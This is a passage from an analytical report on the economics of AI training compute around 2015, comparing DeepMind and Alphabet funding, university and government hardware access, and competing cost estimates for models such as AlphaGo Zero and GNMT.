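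DeepMind may also have used far more computing than it paid for. It spent only about $1.75 million on construction and production equipment in 2019, according to AIwire's *DeepMind, Google's AI Unit, Reports Big Loss* (2020), so it was almost certainly training its models on machines that belonged to other Alphabet companies. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) also lists only 6.7 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating for 2023. That is an average of less than 0.8 megawatts, which might be enough for offices but is far too little for the data centres that trained that year's Gemini models.

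It is not known whether Alphabet charged DeepMind for these machines, or how much. Cottier and colleagues found that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the full development cost of four large models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, and computing hardware for 47% to 64%. The higher share for staff in DeepMind's accounts could mean that Alphabet charged it little for computing, or that many of its projects needed little computing.

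They do show how much a $10 million project would have mattered to DeepMind on its own. At about $1.30 to the pound, the rate Business Insider used, that is about a seventh of the company's likely expenses in 2015, 5% of those in 2016 and 2% of those in 2017. An independent laboratory of that size would have had to consider carefully before spending so much on one program. The sum was negligible for Alphabet, as was DeepMind's entire loss for 2016, which was less than 1% of Alphabet's profit.

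Alphabet kept funding DeepMind as its losses grew. At the end of 2018 DeepMind owed £1.04 billion, including £883 million to Alphabet, according to City A.M.'s *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts*. In 2019 another Alphabet company, Google Ireland Holdings, waived £1.1 billion in loans and interest. Thomson (2020), in *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*, adds that DeepMind's parent promised to keep funding it for at least another year. This support is the best-documented part of the organisational explanation. Since its research did not have to pay for itself, DeepMind could work for years on projects with no customers.

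DeepMind's losses depended partly on Alphabet's internal accounting. All of DeepMind's revenue in 2016 came from work for other parts of Alphabet, so Alphabet could reduce the loss by paying more for the research. According to ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*, DeepMind made its first profit, of £43.8 million, in 2020, while still selling only to Google companies. By 2023 Alphabet was paying it £1.5 billion a year.

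## Why could universities and public laboratories not match them?

Universities used to build most of the models that needed a lot of compute for their time. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) compared about 650 notable models with others of the same period to see who built the top quarter by compute. Academic laboratories built around 65% of these in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. Company-only teams have led since 2017, and their share reached about 81% in 2022.

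Wide use can qualify a model as notable, which favours firms with millions of customers. The researchers therefore counted only models that qualified through citations, historical importance or an advance in the state of the art. This makes it unlikely that the selection rules alone explain the decline. The researchers suggest it occurred because universities have less money, fewer specialised engineers and poorer access to data centres, and because academics often choose problems that need less compute. They did not measure how much each factor contributed.

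### What a university can spend

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) compared spending on computing research at 146 of the most research-intensive US universities. The median university spent $14.9 million in 2024, while the median in states that win little federal research money was $6.1 million. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost $10 million, which was negligible for Alphabet but equal to two-thirds of the overall 2024 median.

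Even the richest academic laboratories would have struggled. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) describes Carnegie Mellon University's robotics laboratory as the world's largest, with a budget of $90 million a year, and puts the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million, well over a third of that budget. At Carey's lower estimate, the program would still have taken a ninth of it.

Universities also cannot spend these sums as a single budget, because most of the money arrives as separate grants for projects that individual researchers have proposed. At the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major US funder of computing research, 19% of proposals succeeded in the 2025 financial year, down from 26%. The NSF also made about 20% fewer new grants, although its total funding held steady. Allen and Taufer interpret this as a shift towards fewer and larger projects, which should make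 big training runs easier to fund, but mainly at universities that already have the staff and equipment to compete for those projects.

### Four GPUs for a few days

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions about the hardware they could use for a single project. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and some of the better equipped could use four for weeks. The survey is only a rough guide to academia as a whole, because it recruited by word of mouth and on social media, and about 60% of respondents were PhD students.

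Four A100s, which are common data-centre GPUs, could provide about 2.5e20 FLOP in a week at a third of their peak speed. DeepMind had used 3.8e20 FLOP for the original AlphaGo more than eight years earlier.

Sharing GPUs makes large runs even harder. Some respondents waited two or three days for GPUs, and longer before conference deadlines. For 41% of them, the institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines, which limited each job to the GPUs in a single machine.

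Renting is rarely an option, since 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. A group that won $1 million could buy five such machines, but would have nothing left to pay its researchers. The 40 GPUs would provide about 1.1e22 FLOP in a month at a third of peak speed. That is more than Google used for its 2016 translation system, GNMT, but about a thirtieth of GPT-3's total.

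A small group also can't make up for having few GPUs by running them for longer. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) reports that the median project among the researchers it surveyed had four people and lasted 123 days. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps of several published models and calculated how long full runs would take. A language model with 6.9 billion adjustable weights would need 170 days on four A100s, which is longer than the median project lasted.

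Their results also show that academics can do more than they often assume. Training Pythia-1B, a smaller language model, originally took 64 GPUs three days. With better software settings, four A100s could repeat the run in 18 days, using less than half as many GPU-days.

Company researchers usually have better hardware, but the typical gap is modest. Besiroglu and colleagues compared the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Teams with industry authors used hardware about five times as powerful as that of academic teams. Sevilla and colleagues' two trend lines were still about 30-fold apart then, so most company researchers were probably not working at the scale of the largest models either. Firms seem to have reserved that much compute for a few projects.

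Comparisons like this depend on what researchers choose to report. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) covers 13,921 papers from leading conferences on language processing, and only 38.5% of them gave both the type and number of GPUs.

### Engineers, professors and the choice of problems

A long training run needs skilled staff. Besiroglu and colleagues note that engineers often have to deal with hardware failures by hand, and that spreading a model over many chips takes specialised skills. Machine-learning PhD students often work alone or in small teams, and they take their experience with them when they graduate.

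Firms also hired the professors who might have led such projects. Some AI researchers could earn millions of dollars a year in industry, which few universities could match. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 faculty members who left North American universities for large firms between 2004 and 2018, or only about 12 a year.

Ahmed and Wahed tried to measure what all this did to academic research. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of these were AI conferences, and the researchers treated the success of AlexNet in 2012 as a shock that affected only those ten. They used the other conferences to estimate the general movements in computer-science publishing, and the years before 2012 to estimate how closely each AI conference followed them. From these they predicted how many papers each type of institution would have published without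 the shock. The estimated effect is the average of

papers actually published − papers predicted.

Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than predicted, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer than predicted, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer.

The pattern fits a shortage of equipment at poorer universities, but not a simple divide between firms and universities, since the top universities gained almost as much as the firms. Some of those gains overlap, because firms worked mainly with top universities and a joint paper counted for both. The method also attributes to deep learning the effects of anything else that changed in AI after 2012, including the hiring of professors. Ahmed and Wahed inferred the role of compute from the words in the papers, without observing how much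 each group had, and concluded that it explained only part of the divergence.

The study also dates the divergence from 2012, three years before the reported break, so it cannot explain the break's timing.

Some academics may not have wanted to match corporate training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that firms value small improvements to a well-studied product, whereas academics look for new ideas, which need not take much compute. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* found that institutions with more computing power tended to produce more cited work, but some with little also produced highly cited papers. A single enormous training run could be a poor use of a professor's limited money.

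### Could Titan have trained these models?

These surveys describe what individual researchers could use. Governments owned far larger machines, including Titan, which was powerful enough to serve as a test of whether the public sector lacked hardware.

Titan began work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in October 2012, three years before AlphaGo, and cost about $97 million. According to OLCF's *Titan, Cray® XK7™*, published by the laboratory's Leadership Computing Facility, it had 18,688 GPUs and a peak speed of 27 petaflop/s, or 2.7e16 FLOP per second. Running for 30 days at a third of that speed, it would have performed

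2.7e16 × (30 × 86,400) × 1/3 ≈ 2.3e22 FLOP,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The result is three and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for GNMT, so Titan would have come out ahead even if that estimate were three times too low.

Researchers applied for time on Titan through competitions such as INCITE, which awarded a total of 1.84 billion core-hours on the machine for 2013 (OLCF, 2013). Each hour on one node, which held an ordinary processor and a GPU, counted as 30 core-hours. Running the whole machine for 30 days would have used 404 million core-hours, or 22% of INCITE's total. The table applies the same assumptions to three models and includes AlphaGo Zero's practice games.

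| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on all of Titan | Share of INCITE's 2013 awards on Titan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015) | 3.8e20 | 12 hours | 0.4% |
| GNMT (2016) | 6.6e21 | 8.5 days | 6% |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 3.4e23 | 14 months | 320% |

On paper, then, the original AlphaGo would have needed only a small award. AlphaGo Zero was out of reach.

The least realistic assumption is that one model could use all of Titan at a third of its peak speed. GNMT ran on only 96 GPUs. If Titan had run at only 3% of its peak, it would have performed 2.1e21 FLOP in a month, less than a third of GNMT's total but more than five times AlphaGo's.

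Titan was also hard to program. *Overview of the OLCF* (Foertter, 2013), a set of slides for the machine's users, explains that they had to divide their work between nodes, then within each node, and then again among the many small processors on each GPU. To help, the facility assigned every INCITE project a permanent staff scientist with a PhD, who could spend about a month fixing a specific problem or join the project's programming team.

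Titan's peak speed is for 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations usually use. Neural networks of the time generally used 32-bit numbers, which Titan's GPUs could process about three times as fast, so the number format would, if anything, have helped with training. Memory was a tighter limit, because each GPU had only 6 gigabytes. AlphaGo Zero's 46.4 million weights would have taken up less than 0.2 gigabytes, but a much larger model would have had to be split between GPUs.

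The queue rules were poorly suited to training neural networks. Foertter's slides show that even the largest jobs had to stop after 24 hours, so a 30-day run would have needed at least 30 separate jobs. Heavy use over the previous eight weeks also affected a project's place in the queue. A project that exceeded its allocation by more than a quarter was ranked as if it had joined the queue a year later.

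Jobs on fewer than 125 nodes had even less time and had to stop after two hours. The stage of AlphaGo's training that used 50 GPUs for a day would have had to run in at least 12 pieces, each queued separately. Training was still possible, because software can save a model's progress and resume later. But the facility had designed its rules for simulations that filled much of the machine, and they were poorly suited to a day-long job on 50 GPUs.

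The US government had enough hardware for a run the size of AlphaGo, and perhaps for GNMT, and an AI project might have won time on it. But the team would have had to compete with projects in fields such as climate science and materials research, then adapt its software and work within the queue. Managers at Alphabet could commit machines to a project on their own authority. This freedom to allocate hardware mattered, as did the total amount of money.

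### Ownership shifted after the break

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. Each had chips suitable for AI and at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. Companies' share of the total performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%.

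The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for public ones. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of about eight. The most expensive government systems, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each, while xAI's Colossus contained about $7 billion of hardware by March 2025.

The data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Governments usually publish more about their machines than companies do, and Google discloses little about how many TPUs it has, so companies probably owned more of that capacity in 2019 than these figures suggest. The shift towards companies is too large for missing data to explain easily, but its exact timing is uncertain.

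Even so, the public sector still had some of the largest known machines more than three years after AlphaGo. Pilz and colleagues attribute the later shift to the commercial value of AI models in the early 2020s, which attracted investment and paid for bigger machines. If they are right, most of the companies' lead in hardware came after the 2015 break and cannot have caused it.

Summit, Titan's successor at Oak Ridge, was the leading system in their data in 2019. At a third of its peak speed for 16-bit numbers, it could have performed the 3.1e23 FLOP used to train GPT-3 in about three days. That figure assumes ideal conditions, but at a tenth of that speed the run would still have taken about a month.

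Academics did use Oak Ridge's machines for AI, but on a much smaller scale. Besiroglu and colleagues identify ProtT5-XXL, a 2020 model of protein sequences, as the largest academic model that learned from unlabelled data. Its developers trained it on Oak Ridge supercomputers with less than 1% of the compute used for the largest industry model.

### Industry's share today

In April 2024 Epoch AI counted 81 models trained with more than 1e23 FLOP. Companies had built 71 of them, universities two and government institutions two, while companies and universities had built the other six together. Epoch AI has since lowered its estimates for two of the 81, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, to well below the threshold, but removing them hardly changes the proportions. It also listed 86 models that might have passed the threshold but whose developers had not released enough detail to tell. Commercial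 secrecy is a common reason for such gaps, so the true industry share may be higher.

Money alone does not easily explain why universities had built only two. Epoch AI estimated that a training run at the threshold would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at December 2023 cloud prices. Many US universities spend far more than that on computing research each year, though they divide it among many projects.

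The most recent figures cover notable models of every size. Industry built 60% of these models in 2023 and nearly 90% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 models for 2025. Companies built 87 of them (91.6%), universities built one, and five were collaborations.

These shares depend partly on how Epoch AI, which supplies the data, classifies models. Its training-cost criterion, described earlier, favours companies. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, a model counts as a collaboration only if universities and companies each supply at least 30% of the authors, so one with a quarter of its authors from universities would count as industry's. Neither rule is likely to explain a gap of 87 to one.

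### Spreading public compute or concentrating it

Public computing programmes have grown, but most of them divide their machines among many users. Allen and Taufer report that the pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. Access to existing national machines is also uneven. The most research-intensive universities supplied about 71% of users from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

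The US Department of Energy opened a larger competition in March 2026, offering $293 million for AI in science through its Genesis Mission. Applicants had about six weeks before the first deadline, which favoured universities with established teams and many administrative staff. The whole sum is about 4% of the hardware cost of Colossus.

Matching the largest companies may not be the best use of public compute. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend spending it on work that firms are likely to neglect, such as independent scrutiny of large models and research on their safety. Much of that work can start from models that companies have already trained.

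Some governments do concentrate their resources. Besiroglu and colleagues single out China, where state-sponsored laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence receive unusually strong support for training large models. The state-funded Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon-180B using 3.8e24 FLOP, the most of any model with publicly downloadable weights in Epoch AI's 2024 count.

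Switzerland planned to provide 10,000 H100 GPUs for its universities, according to Khandelwal and colleagues. If all of them ran together for a month at a third of their peak speed, they would provide about 8.6e24 FLOP, more than twice Falcon-180B's training compute but about a sixtieth of Grok 4's. Every other research group that relied on them would have to wait until the run finished.

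## How much did the runs at the break cost?

Universities had less to spend on a single model than large firms did, but whether this kept them from doing the large runs depends on what those runs cost. Estimates for AlphaGo Zero, for example, range from $600,000 to $35 million, mostly because the estimators counted different things.

### Three prices for one run

The acquisition cost is the price of buying all the chips a run uses, together with their servers and networking. The cloud-price cost is the chip-hours used (chips multiplied by hours) times a public rental rate. The amortised cost is the value the hardware loses during the run, usually plus the cost of electricity.

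Cottier and colleagues base the amortised cost on the hardware's value when the run starts. Suppose a chip and its share of the servers and networking cost A dollars when new. Its value falls as newer chips offer better price-performance, meaning more operations per second for each dollar of hardware. The researchers assume that price-performance improves by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip that has been available for a years is worth

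V = A / 10^(0.14a).

After one year, the remaining value is 72% of the original price. A run then uses up this value at about 32% a year, the rate in the amortisation formula given earlier (0.14 × ln 10). The loss slows as the value shrinks, so a full year's use takes 28%, and applying the 32% rate overstates it. The error is much smaller for a typical run, since the median training time in the researchers' data was about 33 days.

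The original AlphaGo shows how far apart these prices can be. One stage of its training used 50 GPUs for a day. Suppose they were K80s, a data-centre model that Nvidia launched in 2014 for about $5,000. Cottier and colleagues multiply a chip's price by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover networking, so buying 50 would cost about $500,000. Using them for one day would cost about $440 plus electricity.

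Few developers publish both their hardware use and their spending, so Cottier and colleagues could check their estimates against only two models. For BLOOM-176B, an open language model, they inferred that the final run actually cost about $1.2 million. Their amortised estimate was $0.8 million and their cloud estimate was $2.0 million. Meta's training log for OPT-175B implies a cost of $1.98 million, compared with an amortised estimate of $0.7 million and a cloud estimate of $1.5 million. The amortised method may therefore underestimate costs somewhat.

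Both of these models ran on GPUs. Google does not sell its TPUs, so their price is much harder to estimate. For the first generation, Cottier and colleagues put the manufacturing cost at $2,650 per chip and the price of a GPU with equal performance at $11,263. They used the geometric mean of the two, $5,463, as the TPU's price. Their 90% interval for the amortised cost of a TPU run goes from a fifth of their estimate to five times their estimate.

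### AlphaGo Zero, from $600,000 to $35 million

Two separate figures of $35 million exist for AlphaGo Zero, and it is easy to confuse them.

One of the figures is the purchase price of hardware that DeepMind also used for other projects. Carey quotes a press report in which Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, says the program trained on hardware that cost "as much as $35 million". Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) treats the report as relatively untrustworthy because the report gives no direct source for the number.

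The other is a rental bill that nobody paid. An online post, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), estimates what an outsider would have to spend to repeat the experiment. DeepMind had reported 29 million practice games over about 40 days, played on machines with four TPUs each. At 211 moves per game and 0.8 seconds per move, the games would have taken

29,000,000 × 211 × 0.8 seconds ≈ 1.36 million machine-hours,

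or 5.44 million TPU-hours. Google was charging $6.50 an hour, which gives a total of $35.4 million. The post's author warned that DeepMind's own cost would have been different, since the rental rate probably included a healthy profit.

Even as a rental bill, the figure is probably about four times too high. The post applied a rate of $6.50 an hour to each of the four TPUs in a machine, but according to AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units*, that rate paid for a "Cloud TPU" containing four chips. If DeepMind's four TPUs were single chips, the bill falls to $8.8 million. That is still a rough guide, because the Cloud TPU was built for floating-point arithmetic, unlike the first-generation chips that played AlphaGo Zero's games.

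Carey estimated that the final run cost Google about $3 million by dividing the $35 million rental bill by ten, a guess at how much less Google paid than its customers. Adding trial runs gave a range of $3 million to $10 million. The hardware report suggested $10 million to $30 million, and Carey settled on about $10 million overall. Dividing the corrected bill of $8.8 million by ten instead gives $0.9 million for the final run.

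Epoch AI's 2023 study estimated the cost at $1.5 million by dividing AlphaGo Zero's training compute, including practice games, by the number of operations a dollar's worth of typical GPUs would perform in two years. But the study also took the press report as evidence that the true cost was at least $17 million, on the grounds that DeepMind's other projects had probably used about as much of the hardware as AlphaGo Zero had.

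Amortising the hardware gives a much lower figure from the same report. A 40-day run uses up about 3.5% of the hardware's value, which is $1.2 million if the hardware was worth $35 million. Calculating from TPU-hours gives almost the same answer. With servers and networking, each first-generation TPU would have cost about $11,000 new and been worth about half that by 2017, so 5.44 million TPU-hours come to $1.1 million. Epoch AI's current cost table lists $600,000, which is well within the margin of error.

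| What the estimate counts | AlphaGo Zero's cost |
|---|---|
| Buying the hardware, from the press report | up to $35 million |
| Renting TPUs, at $6.50 per chip-hour | $35.4 million |
| Renting TPUs, if $6.50 covered four chips | $8.8 million |
| Final run and trial runs, by Carey's range | $3 million to $10 million |
| Final run, by Carey's estimate | about $3 million |
| Final run, from the 2023 study's GPU price trend | $1.5 million |
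| Final run, amortised, from the current cost table | $600,000 |

The choice of estimate matters for the budget hypothesis because Sevilla and colleagues, who proposed it, relied on the highest one, the rental calculation. They cited it in their appendix as a sign that companies had become willing to spend more. They also gave $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3, and warned that all three estimates were rough. The current cost table lists $100,000 for AlphaStar and $2 million for GPT-3.

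Most of the gap between the GPT-3 estimates again comes from whether the GPUs are priced as rented or owned. The $4.6 million estimate is based on a rental price of $1.50 per GPU-hour and chips running at 25% of their peak speed. The 2023 study assumed $0.52 per hour for a GPU that the developer owned, running at 35% of its peak, and got $1.1 million. AlphaStar's two estimates differ by a factor of 120, which is more than the usual difference between rental and ownership costs can explain, so at least one is probably badly wrong.

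### How much extra spending a break needs

A jump in compute implies a jump in spending, reduced by whatever chips have gained in the meantime. If compute rises from C₁ to C₂ over t years and price-performance follows its usual trend, spending has to rise by a factor of

S₂ / S₁ = (C₂ / C₁) / 10^(0.14t).

Chips provide 1.38 times as much compute per dollar after one year. A hundredfold jump in compute within a year therefore requires about 72 times the spending, and a thousandfold jump requires about 720 times. The exact rate hardly matters over such a short period. Cottier and colleagues quote a 90% interval of 0.10 to 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, and across that range the hundredfold jump requires 66 to 79 times the spending.

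Some of this increase would have happened without a break. Compute for regular-scale models was already growing about 4.3-fold a year, which requires 3.1 times the spending. The break must account for the remaining factor of 23.

This assumes that developers keep buying ordinary chips at ordinary prices. If a firm switched to a chip that did ten times as much work per dollar, its spending would have to rise only sevenfold. Under the budget hypothesis, then, the large models should have cost far more than others of the same date, roughly in proportion to their compute. If cheaper chips caused the break, the costs should be much closer together.

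### Three models from the autumn of 2016

Google and the Chinese University of Hong Kong published three large models within eight weeks of each other in 2016, so the models' costs in Epoch AI's data can be compared directly. The table below also includes two models from 2017. All costs are amortised and in 2023 dollars.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost | FLOP per dollar |
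|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | Google | September 2016 | 6.6e21 | $200,000 | 3.3e16 |
| Xception | Google | October 2016 | 4.4e20 | $10,000 | 4.4e16 |
| PolyNet | Chinese University of Hong Kong | November 2016 | 6.4e19 | $600 | 1.1e17 |
| JFT | Google and Carnegie Mellon | July 2017 | 8.4e20 | $20,000 | 4.2e16 |
| AlphaGo Zero | DeepMind | October 2017 | 6.5e20 | $600,000 | 1.1e15 |

GNMT, Google's translation system, used about 100 times as much compute as PolyNet, an image-recognition network, and cost more than 300 times as much. Google therefore paid about three times more per operation than the university that trained PolyNet, possibly because it used more expensive GPUs. The 2023 study found that Nvidia's data-centre GPUs offered about 2.5 times less performance per dollar than the general trend, while its consumer GPUs followed the trend.

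This is good evidence for the budget view, but budget alone doesn't explain how much a run cost. Google built both GNMT and Xception, which appeared 11 days later and cost a twentieth as much. That 20-fold gap within one rich company is slightly wider than the 17-fold gap between Xception and the university's PolyNet. A large budget made GNMT possible, but someone at Google also had to decide to use that much compute for translation and not for image recognition.

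AlphaGo Zero's low FLOP per dollar in the table is misleading, because the listed compute probably leaves out the practice games while the cost includes them. Including the games, AlphaGo Zero used 3.4e23 FLOP, about 50 times as much as GNMT, but cost only three times as much. If those figures are right, cheaper computation on Google's TPUs explains more of the difference in compute than extra spending does. At Carey's figure of $3 million, AlphaGo Zero would have cost 15 times as much as GNMT, and spending would explain most of the difference. The cost estimates are too uncertain to show which mattered more.

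### Could a grant have paid for them?

Most of these sums are surprisingly small. The GNMT run cost $200,000, which is less than the typical yearly pay of one AI researcher at a large company. Cottier and colleagues put that pay at about $330,000, including shares and benefits. A large research grant could have covered the GNMT run, and many small groups can afford the $10,000 that the Xception run cost.

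The original AlphaGo, the first of the large-scale models, does not appear in the cost table, but the K80 example allows a rough estimate. Running at a third of their peak speed, 50 of these GPUs would take 33 days to perform the 3.8e20 FLOP that Epoch AI lists for AlphaGo, at an amortised cost of about $15,000 plus electricity. The cost would be higher if the compute figure leaves out practice games, but a company smaller than Google could have paid even ten times as much.

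Cottier and colleagues estimate that a developer's total compute for a model, including experiments and failed attempts, is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. For GNMT, this raises the cost to between $240,000 and $800,000, which is a large sum for a university group but not an impossible one.

Acquisition costs make the budget explanation more convincing. GNMT's hardware would have cost $2 million to $20 million to buy, if the purchase price was 10 to 100 times the amortised cost. A laboratory can't buy just 3% of a cluster, so it has to find the full price before training starts. It gets the low amortised price only if it then finds enough other work to keep the chips busy.

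This reply is stronger for some models than for others. The 50 GPUs for AlphaGo would have cost about $500,000, and the 60 that Google used for Xception about $600,000. Universities do buy equipment in that price range. For AlphaGo Zero, the calculation behind the rental bill implies about 5,700 TPUs running for 40 days. Those chips would cost about $62 million new at Cottier and colleagues' prices, nearly twice the figure in the press report. Either amount would be far beyond an ordinary grant.

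Developers could rent hardware instead of buying it, which weakens the reply for models trained on GPUs. Cloud prices average twice the amortised cost, so GNMT might have cost around $400,000 to rent. Cloud companies were already renting out GPUs by then. According to AI Impacts, outsiders could not rent TPUs until February 2018, four months after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. Before then, only Google could train a model with its cheap inference chips, however much money anyone else had.

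### Which entries to doubt

This comparison depends heavily on GNMT, but the figures in its entry may imply an implausibly long training run. OpenAI's notes list 96 GPUs for the system. If they were K80s running at a third of their peak speed, they would need about 300 days to reach the listed 6.6e21 FLOP, and few developers would train one translation model for that long. Ten months on 96 K80s would cost about $180,000 to $250,000, which is consistent with the $200,000 in the table.

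Google may have used many more GPUs for the version it put into service. Finishing in 33 days, the median training time in Cottier and colleagues' data, would have taken nearly 900 GPUs, which would have cost about $9 million to buy. Or the compute estimate could be too high. If 96 GPUs did the work in 33 days, the run would have cost only about $22,000. GNMT would then have cost 37 times as much as PolyNet instead of more than 300 times, and its hardware would have cost about $1 million to buy. These figures would still support the budget explanation, but much less strongly.

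Some of the costs for models trained on TPUs also look implausible. The table gives $4,000 for ViT-G/14, an image-recognition model that Google published in June 2021. Meta Pseudo Labels, another Google image model, came out three months earlier and used slightly less compute, but the table gives its cost as $50,000. Google's chips can't have become 15 times cheaper in three months, so one of these entries is probably wrong.

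Errors this large make it risky to draw conclusions from any single model. They distort a trend fitted to dozens of models less, as long as they are not concentrated at one end of the trend.

### How fast spending grew

The studies disagree about how quickly costs rose, largely because they chose different models.

| Study | Models | Period | Orders of magnitude per year (90% interval) | Growth per year |
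|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | All notable systems | 2009 to 2022 | 0.49 (0.37 to 0.56) | 3.1-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 25 large-scale systems | October 2015 to 2022 | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.4) | 1.6-fold |
| Cottier and colleagues | 41 frontier models | October 2015 to 2023 | 0.38 (0.29 to 0.47) | 2.4-fold |
| Cottier and colleagues | 22 frontier models not trained on TPUs | October 2015 to 2023 | 0.47 (0.37 to 0.57) | 3.0-fold |

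The cost of the large-scale systems grows slowly mainly because of how Epoch AI selected them. It started with the large-scale models of the 2022 study, which stood out from other models of the same date, and added five recent ones. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero flatten both the cost and compute trends of this group. Epoch AI noted this effect but still concluded that spending on the largest systems was growing more slowly than spending on the rest.

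The cost of GPT-4 soon cast doubt on that conclusion. The large-scale line reached about $1 million in mid-2022, but GPT-4, which OpenAI released nine months later, cost an estimated $40 million. The two estimates come from different methods, and according to the 2023 study, its own figures were probably too low by a factor of about four. Correcting for that still leaves a gap of roughly tenfold.

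Cottier and colleagues avoided the problem by taking the ten models with the most compute at each date. They also tried selecting models by distance from the trend and found that this made costs appear to grow more slowly. The cutoff under that rule is too flat, so it excludes many of the cheaper early models that a top-ten rule includes, and the line starts too high. Their estimates also include servers, networking and electricity, which the 2023 study left out, but adding a similar percentage to every model's cost raises the line without changing its slope.

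The treatment of TPUs explains some of the remaining difference. Without them, frontier costs grew about threefold a year, close to the rate for all systems in the 2023 study. All these growth rates have wide intervals, and the one for large-scale systems barely includes the frontier models' 2.4-fold growth.

None of the growth rates is fully independent evidence about budgets. The 2023 study's main method gave every model the GPU price-performance of its publication date, so its cost chart is the compute chart with a slightly gentler slope, and any jump in compute became a jump in dollars. By this method, the average system cost roughly $30 in October 2015, while the line for large-scale systems started at $30,000, a thousandfold gap that is the break in compute converted to dollars. Cottier and colleagues' estimates are more informative because they use the actual hardware behind each model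 where it is known, but their data start in October 2015, so they cannot show what changed then.

In the 2023 study's data, training costs across all systems grew by 0.55 orders of magnitude a year up to August 2015 and by 0.44 a year from September 2015 to 2022. The uncertainty intervals overlap widely, so the apparent slowdown may be noise, but there is no sign that spending on the average notable model began to grow faster. If budgets caused the break, it was through a small number of unusually expensive projects.

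## Did firms become richer, or more willing to spend?

A very large training run requires a developer that is able and willing to pay for it. The largest technology firms were able to pay well before the break, so wealth alone cannot explain why it came in 2015. Alphabet held $58.7 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2013. Chips offered less compute per dollar then, but assuming the usual rate of improvement, training the original AlphaGo would have cost just under $30,000, only about twice what it cost two years later.

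Wealth also grew too slowly. The money spent on one run is

S = F × w,

where F is the money available to the developer and w is the share of it that goes to that run. A hundredfold jump in compute within a year takes about 72 times the spending. Alphabet's research and development budget grew by 13% in 2016. If F is that budget, w had to rise by a factor of 72 / 1.13, or about 64, so nearly all of the jump would have come from willingness.

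### A team that gained a rich parent

The budget explanation is more plausible if F is the money a research team can spend, which may be far less than its parent company owns. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's researchers gained access to a much larger budget and much larger data centres, in time for AlphaGo. On this account, the acquisition was enough to increase what the team could spend, even if Google had not become richer and the researchers had not become more ambitious.

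An email from July 2017 gives this some support. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and research director, told colleagues that DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs for AlphaGo from Google Brain, Google's other main AI research group. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, during a legal dispute with Musk, another co-founder. The figure is a competitor's estimate, and Sutskever did not say which version of AlphaGo it covered. One stage of the original program's training took only 50 GPUs, so 5,000 probably refers to the whole project or to a later version.

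DeepMind's accounts show that its expenses roughly tripled between 2015 and 2016. With F three times as large, w would still have had to rise about 24-fold, though the accounts probably leave out most of the machines DeepMind borrowed. Google's purchase of DeepMind also can't explain the large models Google built without it, such as the language model SNM-skip in 2014 and the translation system GNMT in 2016. Buying DeepMind was itself a decision to spend more on AI research, so it is evidence of willingness as well as ability.

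Comparing firms also counts against ability to spend as the whole explanation. The listed models from late 2015 to 2017 that used at least 1e20 FLOP include one from OpenAI, then a small nonprofit, and one from Carnegie Mellon University, but none from Microsoft or Facebook. Sutskever estimated that Facebook's AI laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000 GPUs, at least 25 times as many as OpenAI's 600. Being rich was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a developer to train a model with 1e20 FLOP. The largest run still came from Google or DeepMind. It was DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero if its practice games count, and Google's GNMT if they do not.

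### Reasons not to wait

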